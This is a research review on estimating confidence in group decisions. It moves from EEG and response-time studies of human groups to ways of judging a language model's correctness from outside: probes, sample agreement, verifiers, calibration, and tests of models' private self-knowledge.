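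Reported confidence was now only weakly related to whether the 14 people's first answers were right, and the relationship was not significant (p = 0.052), even though each person gave 320 answers. Measured confidence still clearly separated right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers merged the pairs into groups of four to ten, weighting votes by reported confidence did worse than a plain majority vote, while weighting them by measured confidence did better than both. In the seven original pairs, measured confidence did better on average, but not significantly.

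The partners were also less accurate. Their first answers were wrong 33.7% of the time, compared with 22.6% for participants working alone, and their second answers were no better. When two partners had disagreed, seeing each other's confidence led them to the right answer about as often as chance would. Participants working alone improved with practice, while the paired participants got worse over the session.

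Valeriani and colleagues suspect that the partners became more cautious and focused on aligning with each other, so they relied less on the gut feeling that helps in such a fast task. Other researchers have studied a related habit, confidence matching, in which partners' stated confidence converges. The group then learns less from each rating about what that person saw. *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* looked for the neural basis of this matching by recording people's brain activity first alone and then with a supposed partner next door.

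The evidence that communication caused the extra errors is weaker. The isolated and paired participants were different people in separate experiments, and the paired session was about ten minutes longer. The paired participants also knew they would get a second try at every question, so they may have taken less care over the first. And Bahrami's pairs, who could talk, gained from sharing their confidence even without feedback. There is stronger evidence that people's reported confidence can stop tracking their accuracy while their brain signals and response times still track it.

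### What people could still add

The next comparison was fairer to reported confidence. *Anytime collaborative brain–computer interfaces for enhancing perceptual group decision-making* (Bhattacharyya, Valeriani and colleagues, 2021) used two video tasks with ten people in each. In one, viewers moved along a dark corridor while figures appeared in doorways for a quarter of a second. In the other, they watched from an outpost at night as a figure walked towards them. In both tasks, they decided whether the figure wore a helmet or a cap. Individuals were right about 80% of the time in the corridor and 86% at the outpost.

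The researchers trained random forests, programs that average the outputs of many decision trees, to predict whether each answer was right. The inputs were different combinations of EEG, response time and reported confidence. The programs therefore used past results to correct the reports as well as the brain signals, at least when the reports were combined with response times.

Groups did best when confidence was estimated from reports, EEG and response time together. Adding reports to the other two significantly improved the decisions of groups of two to eight in both tasks, so people could report something about their own reliability that the sensors had not captured. Adding EEG to reports and response time helped groups of two to eight in the corridor task, and groups of two to five and seven in the outpost task. Combining all three also beat always following the group's most accurate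 member, for groups of two to eight.

Timing might explain part of what the reports added. The EEG that Bhattacharyya and colleagues analysed ended at the click, and people rated their confidence afterwards. *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making* found that EEG revealed people's confidence only after they had responded. Someone who noticed a mistake just after clicking could have reported lower confidence, but the decoder had no data from that moment. A longer recording might have captured some of that information.

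Reports also take time: participants had up to two seconds to rate their confidence, whereas their EEG and response time were available as soon as they answered. Bhattacharyya and colleagues built a system that makes a group decision after the first answer and updates it every tenth of a second, adding any ratings that have arrived. In most cases, its accuracy levelled off well before everyone had answered and given a rating. A group that needs to decide quickly could therefore start with measured confidence and add reports as they come in.

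### Is the faster person the surer one?

Response time is the easiest of these measures to collect, and a partner can observe it without equipment. Poli and colleagues concluded that it would be the sensible choice for small groups, since it did nearly as well as the full system. They also found that a group could save time by listening only to its quickest members. In groups of nine, the three fastest people on each trial took about 610 milliseconds and were wrong 4.4% of the time, compared with about 1,550 milliseconds and 3.8% for all nine.

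Speed was much less useful in a slower task. In *Does interaction matter?*, Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues (2014) analysed 29 pairs of men who knew each other and did a version of Bahrami's contrast task with no time limit. Faster answers tended to be more confident, but always following whichever partner answered faster beat the better partner's own performance in only five pairs. Some people are quicker than others whether or not they are sure, and a programming error in recording the times prevented the researchers from correcting for this.

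The relationship between speed and accuracy can even reverse. In *An Automatic Domain-General Error Signal Is Shared across Tasks and Predicts Confidence* (Davidson, Aiyer and Yeung, 2025), 21 people judged which of two squares held more dots, under time pressure, and then which of two tones was higher, without time pressure. Wrong answers were faster than right ones in the dot task and slower in the tone task. Errors are fast when people guess hastily and slow when the question is hard. A fixed rule that gives more weight to fast answers would have backfired in the dot task. A decoder fitted to past results from that task would have learned to give more weight to slow answers, but what it learned would apply only to that task.

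### Following the surer partner

Bang and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the simple rule of always following the more confident partner could replace interaction. In each of 256 trials, both men privately chose an answer and a confidence level from one to five, and then saw each other's. If they disagreed, one of them, picked at random, decided for the pair. Fifteen pairs could talk before this decision, and 14 could not. Both men learned the right answer after every trial.

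The rule worked well only for evenly matched partners. It beat the better partner when the weaker one's sensitivity was more than about 60% of the better one's, and did worse below that. The threshold is 41% in Bahrami's model of confidence sharing, so real confidence ratings were evidently a poorer guide than the model assumes. The rule was as accurate as the pairs' actual decisions when the weaker partner's sensitivity was above about 80% of the better one's, but less accurate below that.

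The real pairs had learned to favor the partner whose confidence ratings better separated his right answers from his wrong ones. This difference between partners explained about a third of the variation in whom the pairs followed when they disagreed. The rule, by contrast, gave a "4" the same weight whichever partner it came from.

Pairs who could talk did not differ significantly from pairs who could only see each other's numbers, which suggests that this advantage came from each man using his experience of his partner to weigh the numbers, not from conversation. An outside calibrator could weigh them too. Over 256 trials, each man would use each of the five confidence levels about 50 times on average, which should be enough for a program to learn how much one man's "4" is worth compared with the other's.

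Bang and colleagues tested only a cruder correction than this kind of calibrator. They put the partners' ratings on a common scale, which slightly helped evenly matched partners and slightly hurt unequal ones. If the better observer is more confident on average because he is right more often, removing that difference discards information the pair needs. Calibrating each man's confidence against his own results would preserve it.

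The coin-judging study by Meyen and colleagues, in which the log-odds rule matched real discussion, gives this idea some direct support. The groups even tended to be less confident in their joint answers than the rule implied. But the participants' confidence was already fairly well calibrated, so there was no need to determine whose confidence to trust.

A calibrator also needs to know the right answers to past questions, which people seem able to do without. Bang and colleagues point to earlier work with the same task in which pairs improved without feedback, only more slowly, and they conclude that partners may use other signals to learn how much to trust each other. They don't know what those signals are, so it is hard to say whether a program could use them as well as a partner does.

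### Whose monitoring does the decoder read?

Each Essex decoder also had to be trained on a few hundred decisions with known answers, all made by one person on one task in one session. The tasks offered only two options and rewarded speed. Bhattacharyya and colleagues expect poorer results in most real environments and warn that strenuous exercise or intense mental fatigue would probably make the method unusable.

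A deeper limit is that all the signals came from the brains and behaviour of people who may have been monitoring themselves. The dot and tone experiment by Davidson and colleagues makes this a real possibility, because the brain evidently starts evaluating its decisions unprompted. They did not mention confidence until the dot task was over. They trained a program to tell right answers from wrong ones in that task, using the EEG from about 0.3 seconds after each response. The same program could pick out errors in the tone task, and its output was related to how confident people later said they were, even among answers they believed to be right.

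If the Essex decoders were picking up this signal, they were detecting people's self-evaluation before it became a report. The EEG in the polar bear study ran until half a second after the click, long enough to include the signal. But the decoder cannot have depended entirely on it, because the measured estimate still worked among the communicating pairs, where right and wrong answers produced no significant difference at any electrode 0.2 seconds after the click. The decoder may have relied on earlier signs, such as how strongly the brain responded to the picture, or on response time. The experiments did not address whether the brain itself uses those signs to judge its own reliability.

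The studies therefore show that a group can benefit from its members' confidence without the members reporting it. Measurement replaced reporting as the way to get each person's confidence signal into the group's decision, but it did not replace whatever monitoring produced the signal. Testing whether that monitoring is necessary would require a group member who does none.

Valeriani and Poli (2019), in *Cyborg groups enhance face recognition in crowded environments*, came close to this when they added a face-recognition network to groups of people looking for a particular face in a crowd. The network calculated how much each face in the picture differed from the target, and answered "present" if the smallest difference, d, was below a threshold of about 0.526. The researchers wrote a fixed formula that weighted its vote by how far d was from the threshold. A face with d = 0.301 gave its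 vote a weight of about 0.97, while one with d = 0.535, almost at the threshold, gave it about 0.09. The people's votes were weighted using their EEG.

Groups that included the network and used these weights were more accurate than EEG-weighted groups of people alone, at every size the researchers could test. But it is unclear how much the formula contributed, because the network's weights were only slightly higher when it was right than when it was wrong (medians of 0.83 and 0.79). With only 45 errors, that difference was not significant. The network was also right on 84% of the pictures, compared with 72% for the average person, and adding it to a majority vote without confidence weights had already made the groups more accurate.

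## How can an AI system's confidence be estimated from outside?

Outsiders have more ways to estimate a language model's confidence than they had with Valeriani and Poli's face-recognition network. They can record the model's internal activity, ask it the same question many times, have another model check its answer, or look up how often it was right in the past. The table groups these methods by the information they use. Labelled answers are past answers that someone has marked right or wrong.

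| Method | What it sees | Labelled answers needed | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | The model's internal activity | A few hundred or more | Almost none |
| Sample agreement | Repeated outputs | None | Several more answers |
| Verifier | The question and one output | None for a ready-made model, but training one can take millions | One run of another model |
| Post-hoc calibration | The track record of a score | From about 16 to many thousands | Almost none |

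### Probes

A language model processes text in layers. After each layer, every token (a word or word-piece) has a hidden state, a list of numbers (2,304 in Google's small Gemma-2-2b). To train a probe, researchers ask the model many questions with known answers and save the hidden state at one layer and one position, such as the last token of the answer. Logistic regression then turns a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability that the answer is right, as it did with three numbers in the polar bear decoder. Some probes use a small neural network instead of the weighted sum.

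The model computes its hidden states anyway, so running a probe on them adds almost no computation. Probes also need little training data. Srey, Wu and colleagues (*From Signals to Transfer*, 2026) found that probes on Qwen-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, became useful with about 128 to 256 labelled answers and improved only modestly after that, as long as the test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions.

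A probe can predict whether a model's answer will be correct before the model has written it. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) applied probes to the hidden states of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters just after the models had read a question. The probes predicted success better than the models' own stated predictions did. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a similar probe predicted with an AUC of 0.881 whether a program would pass its tests. Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.657, so an outsider could have made a rough prediction without looking inside the model.

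Probes often fail when the questions change. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) asked two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, to judge their own programs, then trained probes to predict whether each judgement was right. On the algorithm puzzles they were trained on, the probes had AUCs of 0.70 and 0.83. On practical tasks that use software libraries, both scored 0.48, no better than chance.

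Probes that predicted whether the program itself was correct did better. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe trained on the puzzles scored 0.66 on the practical tasks, close to the 0.69 of a probe trained on those tasks. But Campos and colleagues found that such predictors mostly detect which problems the model tends to fail. When the programming language changed and the predictors had to rank a correct program above an incorrect one for the same problem, they succeeded only 58% to 64% of the time. These estimates can help a group choose between two models that tend to fail different problems, but they are much less useful for choosing among several answers from one model.

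These failures happen partly because a probe can learn cues that happen to go with right answers in one dataset, such as the length of the answer. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026) made such cues useless by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to predict whether the word fitted, with "True" fitting a right answer and "False" a wrong one. The training data paired right and wrong answers with each word in equal numbers, so an answer's length did not help the probe predict whether the word fitted.

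Bhandari and colleagues trained probes this way on trivia questions for three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. On two other datasets, these probes beat ordinary ones in five of six comparisons. For Gemma-2-2b, the AUC rose from 0.65 to 0.74 on one dataset and from 0.54 to 0.65 on the other. On the original trivia, the ordinary probe was slightly better (0.77 against 0.76), as we would expect if it was using cues that work only on those questions. The two kinds of probe also use different token positions, so the labels may not explain the whole improvement.

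Researchers disagree about how complex a probe should be. Bhandari and colleagues found that small neural networks usually transferred to new data better than weighted sums, while Srey and colleagues found that more complex probes generally transferred worse. The amount of training data might explain the difference, since Bhandari and colleagues used more than 600,000 examples for each model. There may also be no single pattern for a probe to find. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that the patterns marking right answers are nearly unrelated from one task to another, and *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that changing only the instructions in the prompt can alter these patterns.

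### A worked case: Gnosis

Most probes use a single point in an answer. In *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025) built a larger component, Gnosis, that uses the whole answer. It takes the final layer's hidden state at every token and the model's attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on the others. It shrinks both to a fixed size, so judging a long answer takes no more compute than judging a short one. One small network summarises the hidden states, another summarises the attention maps, and a third combines the summaries into a probability that the answer is right.

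Gnosis has about 5 million parameters and leaves the language model unchanged. For each model, Ghasemabadi and Niu generated two answers to each of about 14,000 competition maths problems and one answer to each of 40,000 trivia questions. A program marked the answers against the known solutions. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest model they used, generating the data and training took about 12 hours on two graphics processors and cost $25.

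The Gnosis paper compares Gnosis with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger Google model that read each question and answer and gave a score. The table shows AUCs for answers from two of the five models tested. MMLU-Pro is a set of academic questions that Gnosis was not trained on.

| Questions | Qwen3 4B-Instruct, judged by Gnosis | Qwen3 4B-Instruct, judged by Gemini | gpt-oss-20b, judged by Gnosis | gpt-oss-20b, judged by Gemini |
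|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Gnosis usually did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, though not on gpt-oss-20b's answers to maths and academic questions. Newer verifiers might beat Gnosis more often. Looking at the whole answer helped. On maths answers from Qwen3 1.7B, Gnosis had an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.86 for a probe on the final answer token.

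Gnosis also works on unfinished answers, although Ghasemabadi and Niu trained it only on complete ones. On maths and trivia, it came close to its best accuracy after seeing 40% of an answer. A group could use this to stop a member that is going wrong, or to pass the question to a stronger model. The tests may overstate how well this works, because they left out responses with no valid final answer, which made up 36% of Qwen3 8B's maths responses. Some of these were presumably cut off at the length limit, and an early warning should catch those too.

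### Is this self-awareness?

Ghasemabadi and Niu call Gnosis a "self-awareness mechanism", but the language model makes no judgement about itself. The researchers decided what to predict, marked the answers and trained the component, and the model would write exactly the same answers without it. Gnosis does use evidence that nobody could get from the text alone. Like ordinary probes, it is a borderline case, because its evidence comes from inside the model but the judgement happens outside it.

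One could instead treat the model and Gnosis as a single system in which one part monitors another. Liu and colleagues describe metacognition as a loop of monitoring and control, and a system that stopped or asked for help when Gnosis gave a low score would do both. "Metacognition" is a reasonable word for this, but "self-awareness" still doesn't fit. Ghasemabadi and Niu used a Gnosis trained on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 to judge two larger Qwen3 models. On maths answers from the 4-billion-parameter model, it had an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.96 for a Gnosis trained on that model. Gnosis can do the same job on a model it wasn't trained on, so its output is more accurately called an external estimate based on internal evidence.

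A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe found. To find the part of the hidden state that controls a model's verdict on a program, Campos and colleagues copied a small part of the state from one run into another and checked whether the second run now gave the first run's verdict. At some layers of gpt-oss-20b, it did more than 90% of the time. But the part of the state that controls a verdict can be a poor guide to whether the verdict is right. When the programming language changed, the same part predicted correctness only slightly better than chance (AUCs of 0.52 to 0.58).

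### Agreement among repeated samples

An outsider who can't see a model's internals can ask it the same question several times. Language models generate words partly at random, so the answers may differ. The confidence is m/K, where K is the number of samples and m is the number that match the main answer. If 40 of 50 samples match, the confidence is 80%. This method needs no labelled answers, but it multiplies the computation needed. For free-form answers, another program has to group the ones that mean the same thing.

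Judging a model's confidence by how often its samples agree assumes that its mistakes vary more than its right answers do. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this assumption using runs made by people on a graduate course. They drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, which newer models have since surpassed. On hard science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. Samples from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less often, but their agreement was more trustworthy, with a wrong majority answer in 36% of high-agreement cases.

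Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how widely the meanings of a model's answers varied across 15 extra samples, and looked separately at mistakes that the model repeated in all 15. In four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, this measure separated right answers from inconsistent mistakes well, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. For repeated mistakes, the AUCs were 0.36 to 0.54, often worse than chance. Larger models made fewer inconsistent mistakes but about as many repeated ones.

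Step-by-step reasoning, which most leading models now use, may make this worse. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with their reasoning switched on and off, changing nothing else. Reasoning made the models more accurate but also made their remaining mistakes more alike. For the 8-billion-parameter model on 500 maths problems, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched rose from 38% to 51%. This chance rose in all ten comparisons across five datasets and both models.

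### Verifiers, and the mistakes they share

Asking a different model should help with repeated mistakes if the two models tend to make different ones. Tan and colleagues found some evidence that they do. The larger Llama 3.1-70B repeated the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B got wrong in the same way every time. They then had a second model read each answer, trained a probe on that model's hidden states, and combined it with a probe on the model that wrote the answer. This raised the AUC on repeated mistakes from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93.

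An ordinary verifier returns a score directly, so nobody has to inspect its hidden states. It may be a general language model told to rate answers from 0 to 1, as Gemini was in the Gnosis tests. It may also be a model trained for the job, sometimes on the past answers of many systems. Ghasemabadi and Niu compared Gnosis with two such models, trained on tens of millions of answer pairs with the better answer marked. One of them, with 8 billion parameters, took about 2.5 seconds to judge answers of up to 24,000 tokens, while Gnosis took 0.025 seconds.

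A verifier is limited by its own knowledge. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites a finding by Krumdick and colleagues that models judging without a reference answer agree with human experts mainly on questions the models could have answered correctly themselves. The group could have let the verifier answer those questions. A verifier is more useful when checking is easier than solving, as it often is with a long calculation.

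A model may be the worst verifier of its own answers. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written each answer. They accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models, even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each verifier was and how hard each mistake was to spot.

Mistakes by stronger models are also harder to catch. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 verifiers with 15 answering models and found that weaker models made more obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves. A verifier that catches a weak model's mistakes well may therefore do much worse on a strong model's. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) concludes that a verifier has to be tested on real mistakes by the model it will check, because invented mistakes would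 miss the blind spots that the verifier and the model share.

Leading models may share fewer blind spots than this suggests. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro acted as verifiers, and their errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. Their errors may still be correlated. If two verifiers each erred independently on 20% of cases, both would err on 4%, or 11% of the cases where at least one erred. Still, an overlap this low suggests that a verifier from another developer could catch many mistakes that a model's own developer would miss.

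### Correcting the scores

Each of these methods produces a score, which may not match how often the answers are right. Post-hoc calibration corrects it using past results. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling both start from L, the log-odds of the score, calculated as in the log-odds voting rule:

Temperature scaling: p = 1/(1 + e^(−L/T))

Platt scaling: p = 1/(1 + e^(−(aL + b)))

Fitting sets T, or a and b, to the values that make the past results most probable. Platt scaling dates from 1999, and temperature scaling became popular for neural networks after 2017. The table shows both corrections applied to three scores, with T = 2, a = 0.5 and b = −0.69.

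| Original score | After temperature scaling | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 70% | 60% | 43% |
| 90% | 75% | 60% |

With T = 2, temperature scaling takes the square root of the odds, so 9 to 1 becomes 3 to 1. It can't move a score from one side of 50% to the other, so it can't fully correct a system that is right 43% of the time when its score is 70%. Platt scaling can, because b shifts every score in the same direction. In this example, Platt scaling also halves the odds.

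Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of being right. It sorts past answers by score and merges neighbouring groups when the higher-scoring group was right less often. For example, if answers with a score of 0.6 were right 70% of the time, and an equal number with a score of 0.7 were right 50% of the time, both groups get an estimate of 60%. Because the method is so flexible, it usually needs more data. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) fitted its isotonic and temperature corrections on 12,000 to 15,000 examples.

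A correction to a model's confidence scores that is fitted on one task can make the scores worse on another. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, had eight small models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, rate answers on eight kinds of task, including maths, programming and summarising. They fitted each correction on one task and applied it to the others. Platt scaling made the probabilities worse in 34% of cases and temperature scaling in 13%. Fitting the temperature on 16 labelled answers from the new task instead made them worse in 9%. Having only 24 answers to fit on in each original task probably hurt Platt scaling's results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model, showed a similar pattern. Platt corrections from other tasks made its scores worse on average, while using 16 labelled answers from the new task improved them.

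A change in how a model works can make an old correction to its confidence scores useless. Althoubi found that a higher probability on Qwen3-8B's answer meant the answer was more likely to be right when the model answered without reasoning, but more likely to be wrong when reasoning was switched on. If a temperature fitted without reasoning were then used with reasoning on, higher scores would still go with answers that were more likely to be wrong.

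No method can guarantee a good correction on a new task without any labelled answers from it. Afrin and Shihab prove this with a simple example. Suppose every answer on the new task gets the same score, and either 25% or 75% of the answers are right. The scores are identical in both cases, so the method must return the same probability, which will be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of them. Someone has to check at least a few answers, or have a good reason to believe the new task resembles the old one.

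## Does a model hold information about its own correctness that outsiders lack?

Researchers test whether a model has private information about its own correctness by having two models, A and B, predict whether A's answers are right, then comparing how well they do. If A has no information that B lacks, B should predict about as well as A.

Models' estimates of their own temperature don't show that they have information outsiders lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) notes that a different model estimates the temperature just as well when shown the same prompt and text.

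A fair test runs in both directions, because B may simply be a better predictor than A. Let S(A, B) be A's score at predicting B's correctness. Then

self-advantage = [S(A, A) + S(B, B)]/2 − [S(A, B) + S(B, A)]/2

If A is good at predicting every model, one score on each side of the minus sign rises, and the increases cancel out. The same happens if A's mistakes are easy for every model to predict.

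### Predicting behaviour

The best-known positive result is about behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict what they would do in hypothetical situations, such as the second character of their reply to a prompt, or whether they would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models had to answer immediately, without reasoning in writing. The researchers also trained each model on the same number of facts about another model's behaviour.

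On kinds of prompts that were not in the training data, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. On average, each model predicted itself better than the other model did by about 15 percentage points. More data did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. When Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training, its predictions matched the new behaviour more often than the old (35.4% against 21.7%).

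Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves, internally working out the start of a reply and then identifying the property they were asked about. This would explain why the models failed when the reply was long. When asked to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, they did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether it would change its answer when asked "Are you sure?". It was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

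Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found no self-advantage in models that had no training in self-prediction. They gave 21 open models, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical. They measured the probability each model assigned to each sentence, to see which it was more likely to write, and separately asked the model which sentence was better English. If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities more closely than they match another model's.

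Similar models have similar probabilities, and every model is most similar to itself. To account for this, Song and colleagues included near-twins, models that differ only in the random numbers that start their training. A model's answers matched its twin's probabilities about as well as they matched its own. They got the same result when models chose the likelier next word, even in nonsense sentences, where there was no right answer to make the models agree.

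Song and colleagues suggest that Binder's result may have come from the special training, or from how different the models were. GPT-4o may have predicted Llama badly because the two are unlike, and a model very similar to Llama might have done much better. Some newer evidence suggests that the training isn't necessary. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that models without this training predicted their own behaviour better, on average, than other models did (p = 0.021). But the other models may again have done worse because they were less similar.

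Whether an outside predictor resembles the model matters less for coordinating a group than for a theory of introspection. A model's ability to predict itself is useful to the group if the only outside predictors available are very different models. But a language model can be copied, and as Binder and colleagues point out, anyone with a copy of Llama can give it the prompt and see what it does. Nothing in their experiment suggests that the original has information that the copy lacks.

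Predicting behaviour is also different from predicting correctness. A model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia may correctly predict that it will answer "Sydney" but fail to predict that this answer is wrong. Correctness depends on the world, which the model can't check by examining its own internal state. That state may still contain clues, such as how strongly the model favours its answer over the alternatives.

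### Predicting correctness

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) ran the two-way test on correctness with Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, two open models of similar size. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. The researchers trained each model on about 10,000 records of one model's past successes and failures, then had it predict that model's results on new questions. The predictor saw only the question in one version of the test and both the question and the answer in the other.

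Given only the question, Llama correctly predicted whether it would answer correctly 77.6% of the time, and Qwen correctly predicted whether Llama would 78.2% of the time. Llama answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, so a predictor that always expected success would have done as well, which makes the AUCs more informative than these percentages.

| Predictor | Llama's correctness, question only | Qwen's correctness, question only | Llama's correctness, with answer | Qwen's correctness, with answer |
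|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.732 | 0.788 | 0.784 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.763 | 0.875 | 0.838 |

Qwen was the better predictor of both models. With only the question as input, the formula above gives a self-advantage of about 0.012. For two pairs of smaller models in the same study, it gives 0.009 and 0.005. All three values are positive, but with about 3,500 test questions per model, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

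When the predictors could see the answer, the outsider had the advantage. The formula gives −0.017 for Llama and Qwen, and −0.014 for a smaller pair. Seeing Llama's answers raised Qwen's AUC for predicting Llama's correctness from 0.753 to 0.875, but raised Llama's own only from 0.747 to 0.788. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge. An outsider that knows the right answer can recognize that Llama's is wrong, while Llama may still hold the false belief that led to its mistake.

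A predictor did not have to be the model it was judging, so Xiao and colleagues trained one small model, Qwen3-8B, on the records of eight models. It predicted whether Llama3-70B's exam answers were correct with an AUC of 0.849. Llama's own confidence, measured as the probability it gave to "yes" when asked whether its answer was right, had an AUC of 0.584.

That comparison favours the outsider, because Llama was not trained for this task. A fairer comparison uses a second Qwen3-8B trained only on its own record. It judged its own answers with an AUC of 0.835, while the version trained on eight models scored 0.867 on the same answers. The eight-model version had seen far more examples, but that is a real advantage of outsiders, because they can learn from every model's mistakes. It also scored higher on Phi-3-mini, which was not among the eight, with 0.876 compared with 0.853 for a predictor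 trained on Phi-3-mini's own record.

The predictor was less well calibrated on trivia, a kind of question it had not been trained on. It ranked answers as well as a predictor trained on trivia (AUCs of 0.896 and 0.895), but its probabilities missed the actual success rates by 10.5 percentage points on average, compared with 2.3 for the trivia-trained predictor. Because the ranking was already good, Xiao and colleagues could reduce the average error to 3.1 points by fitting a post-hoc correction on 5% of the trivia data, or about 700 answers.

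### Questions that divide the models

Even if an outside model B predicts model A's correctness well, A may still have private information about it. If A and B usually succeed and fail on the same questions, B's information about its own chances will be nearly as useful for predicting A. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate private information from the effect of this agreement.

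The study used probes, rather than asking the models, to predict whether a given model, A, would answer a question correctly. Each probe read a model's hidden state at the end of the question, before the model began to answer. One probe read A's own state, and others read the states of different models given the same question. The main tests used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma 2-9B on three sets of factual questions and two sets of maths problems.

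On the full test sets, probes on a model's own states did not consistently predict its correctness better than probes on other models' states. Gemma's states did have a somewhat better record than the others at predicting Gemma's correctness on factual questions. But they were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other two models' correctness, so they may just have been more informative in general.

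Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths problems. Ashuach and colleagues therefore rescored the same probes on only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. This time the probe on a model's own states scored higher in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, but it still had no advantage in maths.

The advantage on facts was about 5% of the distance between the outsider's AUC and a perfect score. If the outsider's AUC were 0.50, this would be an advantage of 0.025. When Ashuach and colleagues repeated the test with the larger Qwen3-32B among the outsiders, the three original models had advantages of 0.015 to 0.034, and seven of the nine differences were statistically significant.

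The published figures also imply that a model's own states were a poor guide on these questions. Probes on those states had AUCs of about 0.50 to 0.57 when averaged over layers, and 0.53 to 0.59 at the best layer. So the models seem to have some private information about facts, but a probe that reads it does little better than chance at telling which of two models to follow.

These questions nevertheless matter most to a group. When both members of a pair are right, or both are wrong, it makes no difference whose answer the pair follows, so a confidence estimate can improve the decision only when exactly one of them is right. An estimate that separates easy questions from hard ones extremely well can still be useless here, because an easy question is easy for both. This is why the observers who had a clear view on the same trials gained nothing from sharing their confidence.

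The possible gain is therefore small. Suppose two models divide in this way on 20% of questions, and private information lets the pair follow the right model on 55% of those questions instead of 52%. The pair's overall accuracy then rises by 3% of 20%, or 0.6 percentage points.

Even the modest advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found may overstate how much private information each model has about its own correctness. A probe trained to predict A's success from B's states learns to treat signs of B's success as signs of A's, because the two models usually succeed together. When only one of them succeeds, those signs predict the wrong outcome for A, which could explain part of the gap. That error would still be some evidence for private information, because it would suggest that B's states contain information specific to B. But a group of models could avoid the error if researchers trained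 a probe on both models' states to predict which model was right. That probe could use signs of B's success as evidence for B.

Memory may explain why a model has private information about its correctness on facts but not on maths. Whether it can recall an obscure fact depends on what it happened to learn, while the difficulty of a maths problem is mostly visible in the problem. Consistent with this, Ashuach and colleagues found that the model's advantage on facts was near zero in the early layers, appeared roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network, and grew from there.

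However, the probes read the models' states before the models started on the maths problems. The models then wrote solutions of up to 2,048 tokens and could have made a mistake at any step. A model might have no special information about whether it will solve a problem but still have some about whether the solution it has just written is right.

### What the models say about themselves

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested stated confidence in newer models. They asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks covering general knowledge, law, maths and scientific programming. The models had to reply yes or no.

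Moran and Whiting wanted to know whether a difference in confidence between two models predicts a difference in performance, which they call pairwise calibration. For each question, let

c = A's confidence − B's confidence

d = A's result − B's result

where "yes" and a right answer count as 1, and "no" and a wrong answer count as 0. If A says yes, B says no, and only A gets the question right, then c and d are both 1. The researchers measured how closely c and d move together across all the questions with Kendall's tau, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they agree perfectly.

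The average was 0.037 on general-knowledge questions and 0.025 on olympiad maths. This small relationship disappeared on most benchmarks when Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar overall accuracy. A strong model that usually answers yes and a weak one that usually answers no will have positive pairwise calibration even if neither has any information about particular questions. In that case, the group could learn just as much from a record of their average scores.

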